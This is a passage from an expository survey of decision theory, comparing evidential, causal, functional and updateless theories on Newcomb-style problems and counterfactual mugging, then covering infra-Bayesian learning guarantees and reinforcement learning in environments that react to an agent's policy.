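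All three theories also require time consistency, meaning that after every history the policy must prescribe the action the agent would then rate highest. This condition matters in the first of the two sequential Newcomb problems, where the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The box is initially equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor errs 1% of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
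|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Two further policies, in which the choice depends on what the agent sees, are worth $500,500 under every theory.

For an action-evidential agent, looking is not evidence of what the box holds, so it expects an even chance of seeing the million. Once it has looked, its choice of boxes gives it no further evidence. For a policy-evidential agent, a plan to take one box is good evidence from the start that the box is full, and it would lose nothing by looking if it kept to the plan. But after seeing a full box, it would value taking both at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000, so it would abandon the plan, which is therefore not time-consistent. Both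 evidential agents therefore refuse to look, even for free. A causal agent takes both boxes either way and is indifferent to looking. Its $501,000 is an estimate based on the even starting odds, and against a predictor this accurate it will usually find only $1,000.

In the second problem, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The contract makes taking one box better by $1,000, and the predictor foresees this. Signing and taking one box is worth $700,000 under all three theories. Both evidential agents expect $990,000 without the contract, so they refuse it. The causal agent expects $501,000 without it, so it signs if the offer comes before the prediction. It would buy the contract at any price below $499,000. Because signing causes the prediction, an agent that considers only the effects of its acts can benefit from a better policy.

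The two evidential theories recommend the same actions in both problems but disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents carry it. Taking a cure has a utility of −4, untreated illness −10, and petting a kitten +1. Without treatment, healthy agents always meet a kitten and infected agents meet one 20% of the time. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy agents 20%. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, because petting it is evidence of infection. The action-evidential agent values going untreated at about −4.3, so it takes the cure. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence that it is already healthy. This lowers its estimate of the risk of infection from 50% to 35% and raises the value of going untreated to −3.5, so it refuses the cure.

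That result depends on a quirk of the model. The formula conditions on the agent's actions matching its plan in whatever history occurs. Agents who fall ill without meeting a kitten also take a second action, which has no consequences and is equally likely to match the plan or not, so the calculation excludes half of them. Without that action, the estimated risk would be 51% and the policy-evidential agent would pay for the cure too. If the formula conditioned on the plan itself, whether or not a kitten appeared, the risk would be 20% and the agent would refuse. To do this, the model needs a variable for the policy, separate from the resulting actions.

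### Influence through an act and through a policy

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, supply that variable. In an ordinary causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. They add a mechanism node for each variable, which determines how it responds to its causes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the idea with a man who owns a lawn sprinkler. Whether he turns it on is an ordinary variable, and his watering policy is its mechanism. For Newcomb's problem, the diagram has two routes from the policy to the payoff:

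policy → act → payoff

policy → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent treats its act as set from outside, which cuts the arrow from policy to act. The prediction then stays the same whatever the agent does, so it takes both boxes. An evidential agent treats its act as evidence about its policy, and therefore about the prediction, so it takes one box. Setting the policy changes the payoff through both the act and the prediction, which makes one box the better choice on causal grounds too. Everitt and colleagues found no separate policy version of causal decision theory because their model has no policy node. In that model, setting a policy means setting each action in turn, which doesn't change the prediction.

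Whether a player should cooperate with a twin who runs the same program depends on what it means to set a policy. If it means rewriting the program on one player's machine, the twin's copy doesn't change, and the player does better by defecting. If it means supposing that the program gives a different output wherever it runs, the twin's choice changes too, and the player does better by cooperating. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of change logical and use it to characterise FDT. The table shows which links each method takes into account.

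| Link | Set the act | Set this chooser's policy | Set the function's output everywhere | Treat the act as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaked intention | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictor's simulation | Only if the chooser may be the simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared upbringing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Same program in two machines | No | No | Yes | Yes |

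The last column applies only while the chooser does not know the outcome. For example, a traveller who has already reached the city knows they got the lift, so they learn nothing more about whether they got it by paying for it.

The methods also need different data. To apply EDT, a researcher can observe similar agents and record how well each action turns out for them. To apply CDT, the researcher needs something like a drug trial, assigning actions at random in a way the predictor cannot foresee. To measure influence through the policy, the researcher would assign decision rules at random instead. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment, even in principle, that would measure the effect of a logical change, and they consider this a basic problem for FDT.

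### When the chooser may be the simulation

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that considers only the effects of its act can still have a reason to take one box. Neal made this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). To predict a difficult human choice almost perfectly, a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the chooser cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. In the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box.

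*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works out the case of a chooser who thinks they are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser. Taking one box is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. More generally, if c is the probability of being the simulation, taking one box is better when c × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − c) × $1,000, which only requires c to be above about 0.1%.

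The argument extends to less reliable predictors. Suppose the predictor runs a simulation with probability r and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box. The forecast is then right with probability p = r + (1 − r)/2, or 75% when r = 0.5. On average there are 1 + r choosers, one real and r simulated. Under a rule that philosophers call thirding, the chooser's probability of being the simulation is the simulated share of this total, r/(1 + r). A causal agent then takes one box when r × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005, which is exactly the evidential threshold. Under a rival rule called halfing, the probability of being the simulation is r/2 and the threshold rises to about 0.501.

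The simulated chooser must also care about money that only the original can collect. Neal supposes that it sympathises with the original, or that both would have given the money to charity. The source of the predictor's errors matters too. Errors by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box don't weaken the argument. But if the simulation goes wrong whenever the person thinks of a certain objection, someone who has just thought of it can no longer rely on the predictor's record. In the 2026 paper, Neal adds that a predictor who runs several unreliable simulations may give the chooser a reason to decide at random.

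Wyeth accepts the simulation argument, but would take both boxes if certain of not being in a simulation. A chooser can be certain of this when the predictor reads the chooser's mechanism without running it. Suppose the predictor inspects a program, sees that every branch ends in "take one box", and fills the box. The predictor never simulates the decision, so whoever is choosing is real and gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. A causal agent takes both, while an evidential agent still takes one. The same applies if the predictor directly reads neurons or genes. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the forecast is based on genes, even a commitment made in infancy would come too late to influence it.

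They also consider a bolder reply, that a chooser should identify with anything sure to act as the chooser does, including a forecast that involves no simulation. This can work even when the match is imperfect. In one example, an imperfect twin behaves as if she ran three copies of the chooser and followed the majority five times in six. If the chooser has suitable beliefs about which copy they are, the policy that is best in advance is among those CDT allows.

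But their constructions require the other party's behaviour to change gradually as the chooser's probabilities change. Nozick's predictor violates this condition because he leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to decide by chance. If he can read the chooser's probabilities, he leaves it empty even when the chance of taking both boxes is one in a million. A predictor who only simulated the chooser a few times would almost certainly miss so small a chance. Cooper and colleagues prove that when the other party's behaviour can jump in this way, there are problems where a causal agent would reject the best policy under any reasonable belief about which copy it is. In those problems, the theorist has to evaluate the policy itself.

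## Theories of the best policy

Action theories rank the actions available after a given history, and policy theories rank complete policies. Their standards are:

best action after h = arg max over a of Σ P(o if a, given h) × u(o)

best policy = arg max over π of Σ P(o if π) × u(o).

The policy formula differs from the action formula in two ways. It ranks policies instead of actions, and it omits "given h", so it uses the probabilities the chooser held before observing anything. Ranking by those earlier beliefs is usually called updatelessness. People often conflate the two changes because the best-known policy theory makes both. But a chooser can also rank policies by its current beliefs, or single actions by its earlier ones.

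Updatelessness often changes nothing. If policy π prescribes action a after history h, its expected utility splits into two parts:

EU(π) = P(h) × EU(a, given h) + the contribution of the cases where h doesn't occur.

If the choice of a affects neither P(h) nor the payoff in cases where h never happens, the best action by current beliefs is also the best by earlier beliefs. Switching to the earlier beliefs multiplies every option's value by P(h) and adds the same constant, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. The best action can differ between the two only if something responds to what the chooser would do after h, either by making h more or less likely or by changing the payoff in cases where h never happens.

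*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, offers two useful terms for this conflict. A plan is rationally choosable if choosing it would be rational when the options are complete plans. It is rationally implementable if, at every step, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Predictors can create situations where the best plan is rationally choosable in advance but not rationally implementable by an agent that keeps updating.

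### A million in plain sight

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the chooser can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects that the chooser would leave the small box behind on seeing the large one full. Suppose its forecasts are right 99% of the time.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected value |
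|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $10,010 |

The best policy takes the small box when the large one is empty, because the predictor doesn't consider that situation. It beats always taking both boxes once the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 0.50025. This threshold is lower than the 0.5005 in the ordinary problem because the policy still collects $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty.

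An agent that ranks actions by its current beliefs takes both boxes after seeing the million. Its choice can't remove the money, and because the agent can already see the money, the choice is no longer evidence of whether it is there. EDT, which takes one box in the ordinary problem, therefore takes both here, as CDT does, and both average $11,000.

FDT leaves the small box, and Schwarz objects that it gives no weight to something the chooser can plainly see. A defender can answer that people who would take both boxes see a full one only 1% of the time. Both points are correct, and the dispute is over which group to compare. Among people looking at a full box, those who take both get $1,000 more than those who leave the small one, but among everyone who enters the game, those who would leave the small box do far better on average.

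### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov introduced another case in a forum post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 19 March 2009. Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the chooser for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the chooser $10,000, but only if the chooser would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is now asking for the $100. The chooser had never heard of the game before the toss, so could not have signed a binding contract, and will never meet Omega again.

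Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit. A causal agent refuses, unless it thinks it may be a simulation that Omega is running. An evidential agent refuses too, since it already knows that the coin landed tails and that no $10,000 is coming. Only an agent that still uses its beliefs from before the toss will pay. Omega needn't be perfect: if its forecasts are right with probability p, paying is the better policy when p exceeds 0.505.

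One commenter on the post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega then announces that it would have handed over $10,000 if its simulation of the chooser had not refused to pay. Anyone hearing this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. A sceptic replies that the two results are no longer equally likely, because the toss is over. The sceptic is right about the chooser's present interests, but assumes that the chooser should use present beliefs, which is the point in dispute.

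A symmetric version of the game makes refusal look worse. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the chooser would also have paid on the other result. People who pay always gain $9,900, while people who refuse get nothing. This version is a stronger objection to CDT than to EDT, because an evidential agent may treat its payment on heads as evidence that it would have paid on tails.

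Another commenter invents a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If q is the prior probability of meeting the rival instead of Omega, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q. Paying is better only while q is below about 0.33. An updateless chooser must still take the rival into account after meeting Omega, because the rival's payment depends on what the chooser would do on meeting Omega. The right policy depends on how likely various predictors seemed before any of them appeared.

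### From choosing an output to choosing a mapping

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, first described what became updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a forum post of August 2009. Dai asks what a program S should return when it receives an input X containing all its memories and observations. The world is itself a program, or one of several candidate programs, and S runs somewhere inside it. For each possible output Y, a component that Dai calls the mathematical intuition estimates how the world programs would run if S returned Y. The agent picks the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this value as

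EU(Y for input X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over execution histories E,

where M is the probability that the mathematical intuition assigns to E. Worlds that X rules out stay in the sum. After tails in counterfactual mugging, the sum still includes the run in which the coin lands heads, so the agent pays.

An agent of this kind can still learn. In Dai's example, the agent watches balls being drawn one at a time from an urn of five red and five white balls, and must predict each colour. The output that scores best over all possible orders is the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. After one red ball is drawn, that is 4/9, the same as the standard Bayesian answer. The agent never revises its probabilities for whole worlds, but it gives different outputs for different inputs.

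In February 2010, Dai published a fix for a case that the first version could fail. Two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. If copy 1 thinks copy 2 is equally likely to give either answer, both of its options have an expected total of $10, half of the possible $20. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, copy 1 answers A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also answers A, so they get nothing. A mathematical intuition that happened to expect A from copy 1 and B from copy 2 would lead them to give different answers, but the theory doesn't require one.

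The repaired theory, UDT1.1, ranks mappings from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The mappings that give both copies the same answer are worth nothing. "1 says A, 2 says B" and "1 says B, 2 says A" are each worth $20, so they still tie. But both copies run the same calculation over the same list of mappings, so the tie-breaking rule picks the same mapping for both, and each copy gives the answer listed for its own number. Dai now calls the original version UDT1.

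UDT1 can also lead to a poor outcome when there is no tie. Suppose an agent sees a coin land and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If it treats that other choice as independent of its own and thinks it more than two-thirds likely to be $10, asking for $10 has the higher expected value. An agent using UDT1.1 compares the mappings from coin results to choices, and asks for $20 whichever way the coin lands.

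The coordination case requires choosing a mapping, but it doesn't require updatelessness. A copy that has updated on being number 1 still gets $10 from either of the good mappings. The cases together separate the two ideas:

| What the agent ranks, and by which beliefs | Large box visibly full | Omega asks after tails | Two numbered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, current beliefs (CDT, EDT) | Takes both | Refuses | Can fail |
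| Actions, earlier beliefs (UDT1) | Leaves the small box | Pays | Can fail |
| Policies, current beliefs | Takes both | Refuses | Succeeds |
| Policies, earlier beliefs (UDT1.1) | Leaves the small box | Pays | Succeeds |

### Supposing a different policy

To rank policies, a theorist needs to know what would happen under policies the agent won't adopt. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly present FDT as a choice of one output, but mention that they prefer a form that ranks policies. In that form, the agent picks the policy that would have the highest expected utility if the agent's decision procedure carried it out wherever the procedure runs. This form of FDT gives the same answers as UDT1.1 in all three cases.

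A policy-based version of CDT supposes only that someone sets this chooser's policy from outside at a particular time. The theorist then traces the ordinary effects. If the policy is set before the predictor examines it, the best policy is to leave the small box and pay Omega. If it is set afterwards, the best policy is to take both boxes and keep the $100.

The result depends on where one changes the mapping as well as when. If the numbered copies run on separate machines, changing the mapping on one machine doesn't change the other machine's answer, and the original tie returns. If both machines copied their mapping from a common original, setting that original solves the problem. Policy-based CDT therefore doesn't determine which policy is best until someone specifies which physical thing to change and when.

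FDT avoids that choice because a mathematical function has no location or date. But it relies on the contradictory suppositions discussed earlier, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for handling them. Schwarz doubts that the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. UDT also lacks a general method, since McAllister's formulas require the mathematical intuition, M, to return a probability for every output or mapping but don't specify how to calculate it.

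Cooper and colleagues also show that we can't always avoid these suppositions by keeping CDT and giving the chooser suitable beliefs about which copy it is. For any theory in a very broad class of theories about such beliefs, there are problems where the beliefs leave a CDT agent free to follow any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even though those policies differ in value.

### Hypotheses that respond to the policy

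In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. The agent ranks each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. Kosoy and Appel designed this for agents that can't hold a complete model of their surroundings, for instance because the surroundings contain the agent itself or others as complex as it is. A hypothesis can describe the parts of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest unspecified.

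*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* defines a law as a function that assigns each policy a set of possible distributions over histories. A theorist can build a law from ordinary environments with the Nirvana trick, which uses one environment for each forecast a perfect predictor might have made and adds a fictitious infinite reward wherever the agent contradicts the forecast. Because the agent judges each policy by its worst case, it ignores environments where the policy contradicts the forecast.

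| Problem and policy | If the forecast was "one box" or "pay" | If the forecast was "both boxes" or "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb: take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Mugging: pay | $4,950 | Infinite | $4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | Infinite | $0 | $0 |
| Transparent Newcomb: leave the small box only if the large one is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
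| Transparent Newcomb: take both | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box and pays Omega, without supposing that a function returns a different output. However, the construction fails in the transparent problem. If the predictor expected the chooser to take both boxes, the large box is empty, so the chooser never gets the chance to contradict the prediction. A small error rate fixes this. If the predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time, the chooser sometimes sees it full and leaves the small box, which rules out that environment too.

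The mathematical results for repeated problems of this kind assume pseudocausality, the condition that a policy does as well as the best policy if it agrees with the best policy in every situation that actually arises under it. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates this condition. A person who always takes both boxes always finds the large box empty. The best policy also takes both boxes in that situation, yet this person gets $1,000, while someone following the best policy gets $1,000,000.

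Infra-Bayesian agents do update, but they keep the expected value of each ruled-out branch as a fixed sum, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. After the coin lands tails, in the environment where Omega expected payment, the agent still counts 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 from heads. Paying is worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, as it was before the toss, and refusing still has a worst case of $0, so the agent pays.

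In the same paper, Aryal and colleagues report the first working program to combine these parts, for single-step problems. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold $1 and $10, and the program takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55, the correct threshold for those sums. This shows that the program calculates the best policy correctly, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the programmers gave the program both the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

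In an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism basically solves the problems behind UDT, which nobody had fully formalised. The calculations above support that for ordinary Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. Transparent Newcomb needs either the small error rate or a law that someone writes down directly.

### What such an agent can learn

The guarantees that researchers have proved for learning with such hypotheses concern regret, the shortfall from a benchmark over T rounds:

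regret = T × V* − expected total reward.

V* is the highest reward per round that the learner could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not which of the permitted outcome distributions it would face. An opponent may choose among those distributions in each round and may base the choice on earlier rounds. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved the first bounds of this kind for problems in which the learner repeatedly picks one option, or arm. For a large class of these problems, regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, the total shortfall is about 10 times as large, so the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large.

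*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to tasks with many steps by treating a complete policy for one episode as a single action. In one standard setting with a limited number of states, it improved the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, but its algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gave an efficient algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. Its simplest learner keeps a record of the average outcomes shown to be possible and picks the arm with the best worst case among them. It enlarges the record whenever an average outcome falls outside it. A more elaborate version achieves T^(1/2) growth in polynomial time. Several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably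 have no efficient learner.

These results matter for policy theory because the outcomes a model permits can depend on the whole policy for an episode, as they do when a predictor reads that policy. The guarantee carries over to Newcomb-like problems only if the same kind of problem recurs over many episodes and the learner's hypotheses include a true partial description of the predictor. Another obstacle is the number of policies, which exceeds a million (2^20) with one yes-or-no choice after each of 20 possible observations. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient learner relies on a linear structure that a collection of policies may not have. Regret against a worst-case benchmark also does not show how well the learner would do in a single meeting with Omega.

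### Beliefs that the agent never corrects

An updateless agent acts on beliefs it held before it had evidence, and those beliefs may be badly wrong. Wyeth develops this objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). Under the strictest form of UDT, an agent should keep every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible time. That may be before it existed, since others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point, it would know only what it could work out about the universe by pure reason.

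The objection is stronger when mathematical beliefs are included. UDT needs probabilities for mathematical claims, because its agents can't work out every consequence of their own code. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, provides them. It assigns each claim a probability and keeps adjusting these probabilities so that no efficiently computable strategy for betting at those odds can make unlimited gains at limited risk. The probabilities improve with time, but an agent that is updateless about mathematics keeps acting on early ones.

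Suppose an agent once gave a 1% chance to a certain large number's being prime, and the number is composite. Every day Omega asks for $100, and explains that it would have paid $10,000 that day if the number had been prime and the agent was one that pays when it is composite. By the early beliefs, the policy of paying is worth

0.01 × $10,000 − 0.99 × $100 = $1 a day.

The agent therefore pays every day, even after it has factored the number itself. It loses $36,500 a year and never receives anything, because every offer depends on the same early mistake. If each offer depended on a fresh coin toss instead, paying every day would soon make the agent rich.

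An updateless theorist might reply that the agent cares about other possible worlds. Dai suggests a default in which an agent has preferences over all mathematical structures, which on one view all physically exist. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in such a multiverse, and expects agents that care about it to lose out in this universe to agents that care only about this one. The defence is even weaker in the prime number case, because no consistent mathematical structure contains a composite number that is prime.

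A simpler remedy is to start the commitments later. Wyeth suggests starting them when the agent comes into existence, or shortly afterwards, when it knows the basic facts about the universe. Because the agent couldn't have thought of every promise at once, it could work out later which ones it would have made at that time. An agent that starts after learning that the number is composite saves its $100 a day, but an agent that starts after learning how Omega's coin landed forgoes a policy worth $4,950. Starting later leaves the agent with fewer early mistakes to live with, but also with fewer predictors it can benefit from. Wyeth prefers an evidential agent that uses everything it now knows to choose a policy for the future, much like the policy-evidential agent discussed earlier. Such an agent does well in the Newcomb-like problems that it foresees.

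Others would change how UDT uses its early beliefs. In open-minded versions, an agent that thinks of a possibility it had overlooked revises those beliefs and acts as if it had always known of the possibility. This helps when the agent overlooked something, but less clearly when it considered a possibility and misjudged it. Geometric UDT replaces the weighted sum over hypotheses with a bargain among them. If the fallback is to refuse Omega, a standard bargaining solution rules out paying in the prime-number case, because paying would leave the agent worse off under one hypothesis. The solution could still allow a package of deals that left the agent better off under both.

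Worst-case reasoning also reduces the damage from a bad prior. Aryal and colleagues tested agents on two slot machines, one of which paid out more often but in "risky" worlds could also cost 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, ordinary Bayesian agents whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1% had a catastrophe rate of 65%. The infra-Bayesian agent, which considered risky worlds possible without assigning them a probability, had a rate of 4%, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. However, worst-case reasoning does poorly when danger is rare. In a setting where 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. Worst-case reasoning also protects an agent only against dangers that its hypotheses include.

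### Too many versions and open problems

Another complaint is that "updateless decision theory" isn't a single theory. UDT1 and UDT1.1 can give different answers to the two numbered copies, and both rely on an unspecified mathematical intuition. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024) uses logical induction to adapt the idea to agents with limited computing power. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, in the same series, divides an action's value into its effects on the future, on the past and on other branches. A fourth term corrects for the special power of early commitments, which a later self would otherwise ignore. An agent that expects predictors to be rare can spend little time on anything but the ordinary effects on the future. These changes make the theory more practical, but they also mean that an argument for one version may not apply to the others.

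In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, and lists several problems that it exposed. One concerns a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, who meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once without knowing which theory the other uses. Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and 90% of the players use UDT. If the UDT agents cooperate, each averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they all defected, each would get only 1, so cooperating is their better policy. But the CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6.

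Defenders answer that the CDT agents profit from being a minority that others can't identify, and that any small group whose members cared only for one another could do the same. But a UDT minority would have no such advantage. If only 10% of players used UDT, cooperating would earn them 0.3 on average, so they would defect too and everyone would get 1. In this game CDT never does worse than UDT, so a CDT agent has no reason to switch.

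Another of Dai's problems is that people care about themselves in particular, but UDT's utility function covers the whole history of the world and doesn't mark anyone as "me". A selfish agent that doesn't yet know which of two copies it will be would want them to share a prize, but once it knows, it would want the whole prize for itself. Agents that benefit from committing first also have a reason to race to commit before they have thought carefully, and Dai sees no obvious way to make an agent updateless about mathematics without running into such races. Finally, UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and work out which other agents' decisions match its own. People can't read their own source code, and Dai doesn't know how they should judge whose decisions match theirs.

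## Learning systems whose policies are predicted or read by others

Wyeth knows of no practical application for policy theory and guesses in *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* that FDT outperforms CDT on very few problems unless the agents are simple programs that someone can clone perfectly. But engineers who have never heard of FDT can run into similar problems.

Suppose an engineer has a self-driving car choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving may well perform better. The company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers soon learn that they can cut in front of these cars, so journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial didn't measure the effect of being known to drive carefully.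 *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and cites reports that people bully timid automated cars. It also describes viewers who skip a cat video because they know that the recommendation system would respond with many more.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues model cases in which others predict or read a learning system's policy as Newcomblike decision processes. These are Markov decision processes in which the reward and the next state can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action. The model is broader than a game between rational players because the environment need not respond rationally to the policy.

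Their version of Newcomb's problem has small payoffs. The transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor, who knows p, fills the opaque box with that same probability. Taking one box is therefore worth 10p on average, and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole is worth

V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

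The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate of what each action pays and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If it starts at p = 0.9, it records about 9 for one box and 14 for both, so it shifts towards taking both. As p falls, the opaque box is empty more often and both estimates fall, but the gap stays at 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and earning 5 instead of 10.

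A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy here. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind converges to a policy, that policy is ratifiable. Otherwise, the learner would eventually estimate a higher reward for some other action and move away from the policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that, in the long run, it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. Standard methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the first condition if they keep exploring and use suitable learning rates, and if the environment's response is a continuous function of the policy.

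A learner that stops exploring can settle on taking one box, but only because it never finds out what taking both would pay. Ratifiable policies can also differ in value. Suppose an agent plays a game against someone who uses the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but they earn 2, 1, and about 0.67 on average, respectively.

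The result depends on the predictor responding to the policy. If the predictor instead forecasts each action with 99% accuracy, and the agent cannot surprise it by randomising, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Taking one box then pays far more on average, and the learner comes to prefer it. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes early experiments in which simple learners, including SARSA, learned the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. A program can therefore learn to take one box without using policy theory.

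### Learners that never settle

Sometimes a learner cannot reach any ratifiable policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted where the agent will be tomorrow and will go there. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. If it always chooses the same city, it meets Death. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a common kind of learner nearly always takes the action it rates highest and explores with a small probability, so it never chooses the two cities equally often and never settles on a policy.

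Softmax learners do better because they give each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour actions with higher estimates, and it usually falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested these learners on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. In at least 20,000 simulations for each of many cooling schedules, the learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which even slow cooling fails, because any learner near the only ratifiable policy, an even mixture of the three actions, tends to drift away from it.

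A learner that never settles on a policy can do better than one that settles on a ratifiable policy. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each move a third of the time, which earns −3 on average. Always playing rock draws every game and earns 0, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the copied rock. In simulations, a learner that explored 1% of the time switched between favourite moves in longer and longer cycles. While it keeps to one favourite, it earns about −0.09 per game, far more than the ratifiable policy earns. Bell and colleagues think that even the long-run frequencies of such a learner's moves never settle, but they have not proved it.

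### Retraining in an environment that reacts

Another group of researchers started from systems that developers deploy, observe and retrain. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic let the rewards and transition probabilities change with the deployed policy. Let V(π, π′) be the value of following policy π in the environment that results from deploying π′. They define two standards:

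- A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π), so that its value includes the environment's reaction to it.
- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy does better in the environment that π produces.

A performatively optimal policy is simply the best policy. Stability is essentially ratifiability under another name, since both require the policy to be a best response to the environment it brings about. In the Newcomb game above, the value of taking one box with probability p when the predictor expects probability p′ is

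V(p, p′) = 5 + 10p′ − 5p.

Raising p lowers the reward by 5 directly and raises it by 10 through the predictor. Ordinary training holds the environment fixed when it calculates an improvement, so it counts only the loss and lowers p. The size of the mistake depends on how strongly the environment reacts. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions and a parameter ε below 1/4. A stable policy earns 0.5 per step, and the optimal policy earns 0.5 + ε/8, which is only 5% more when ε is 0.2.

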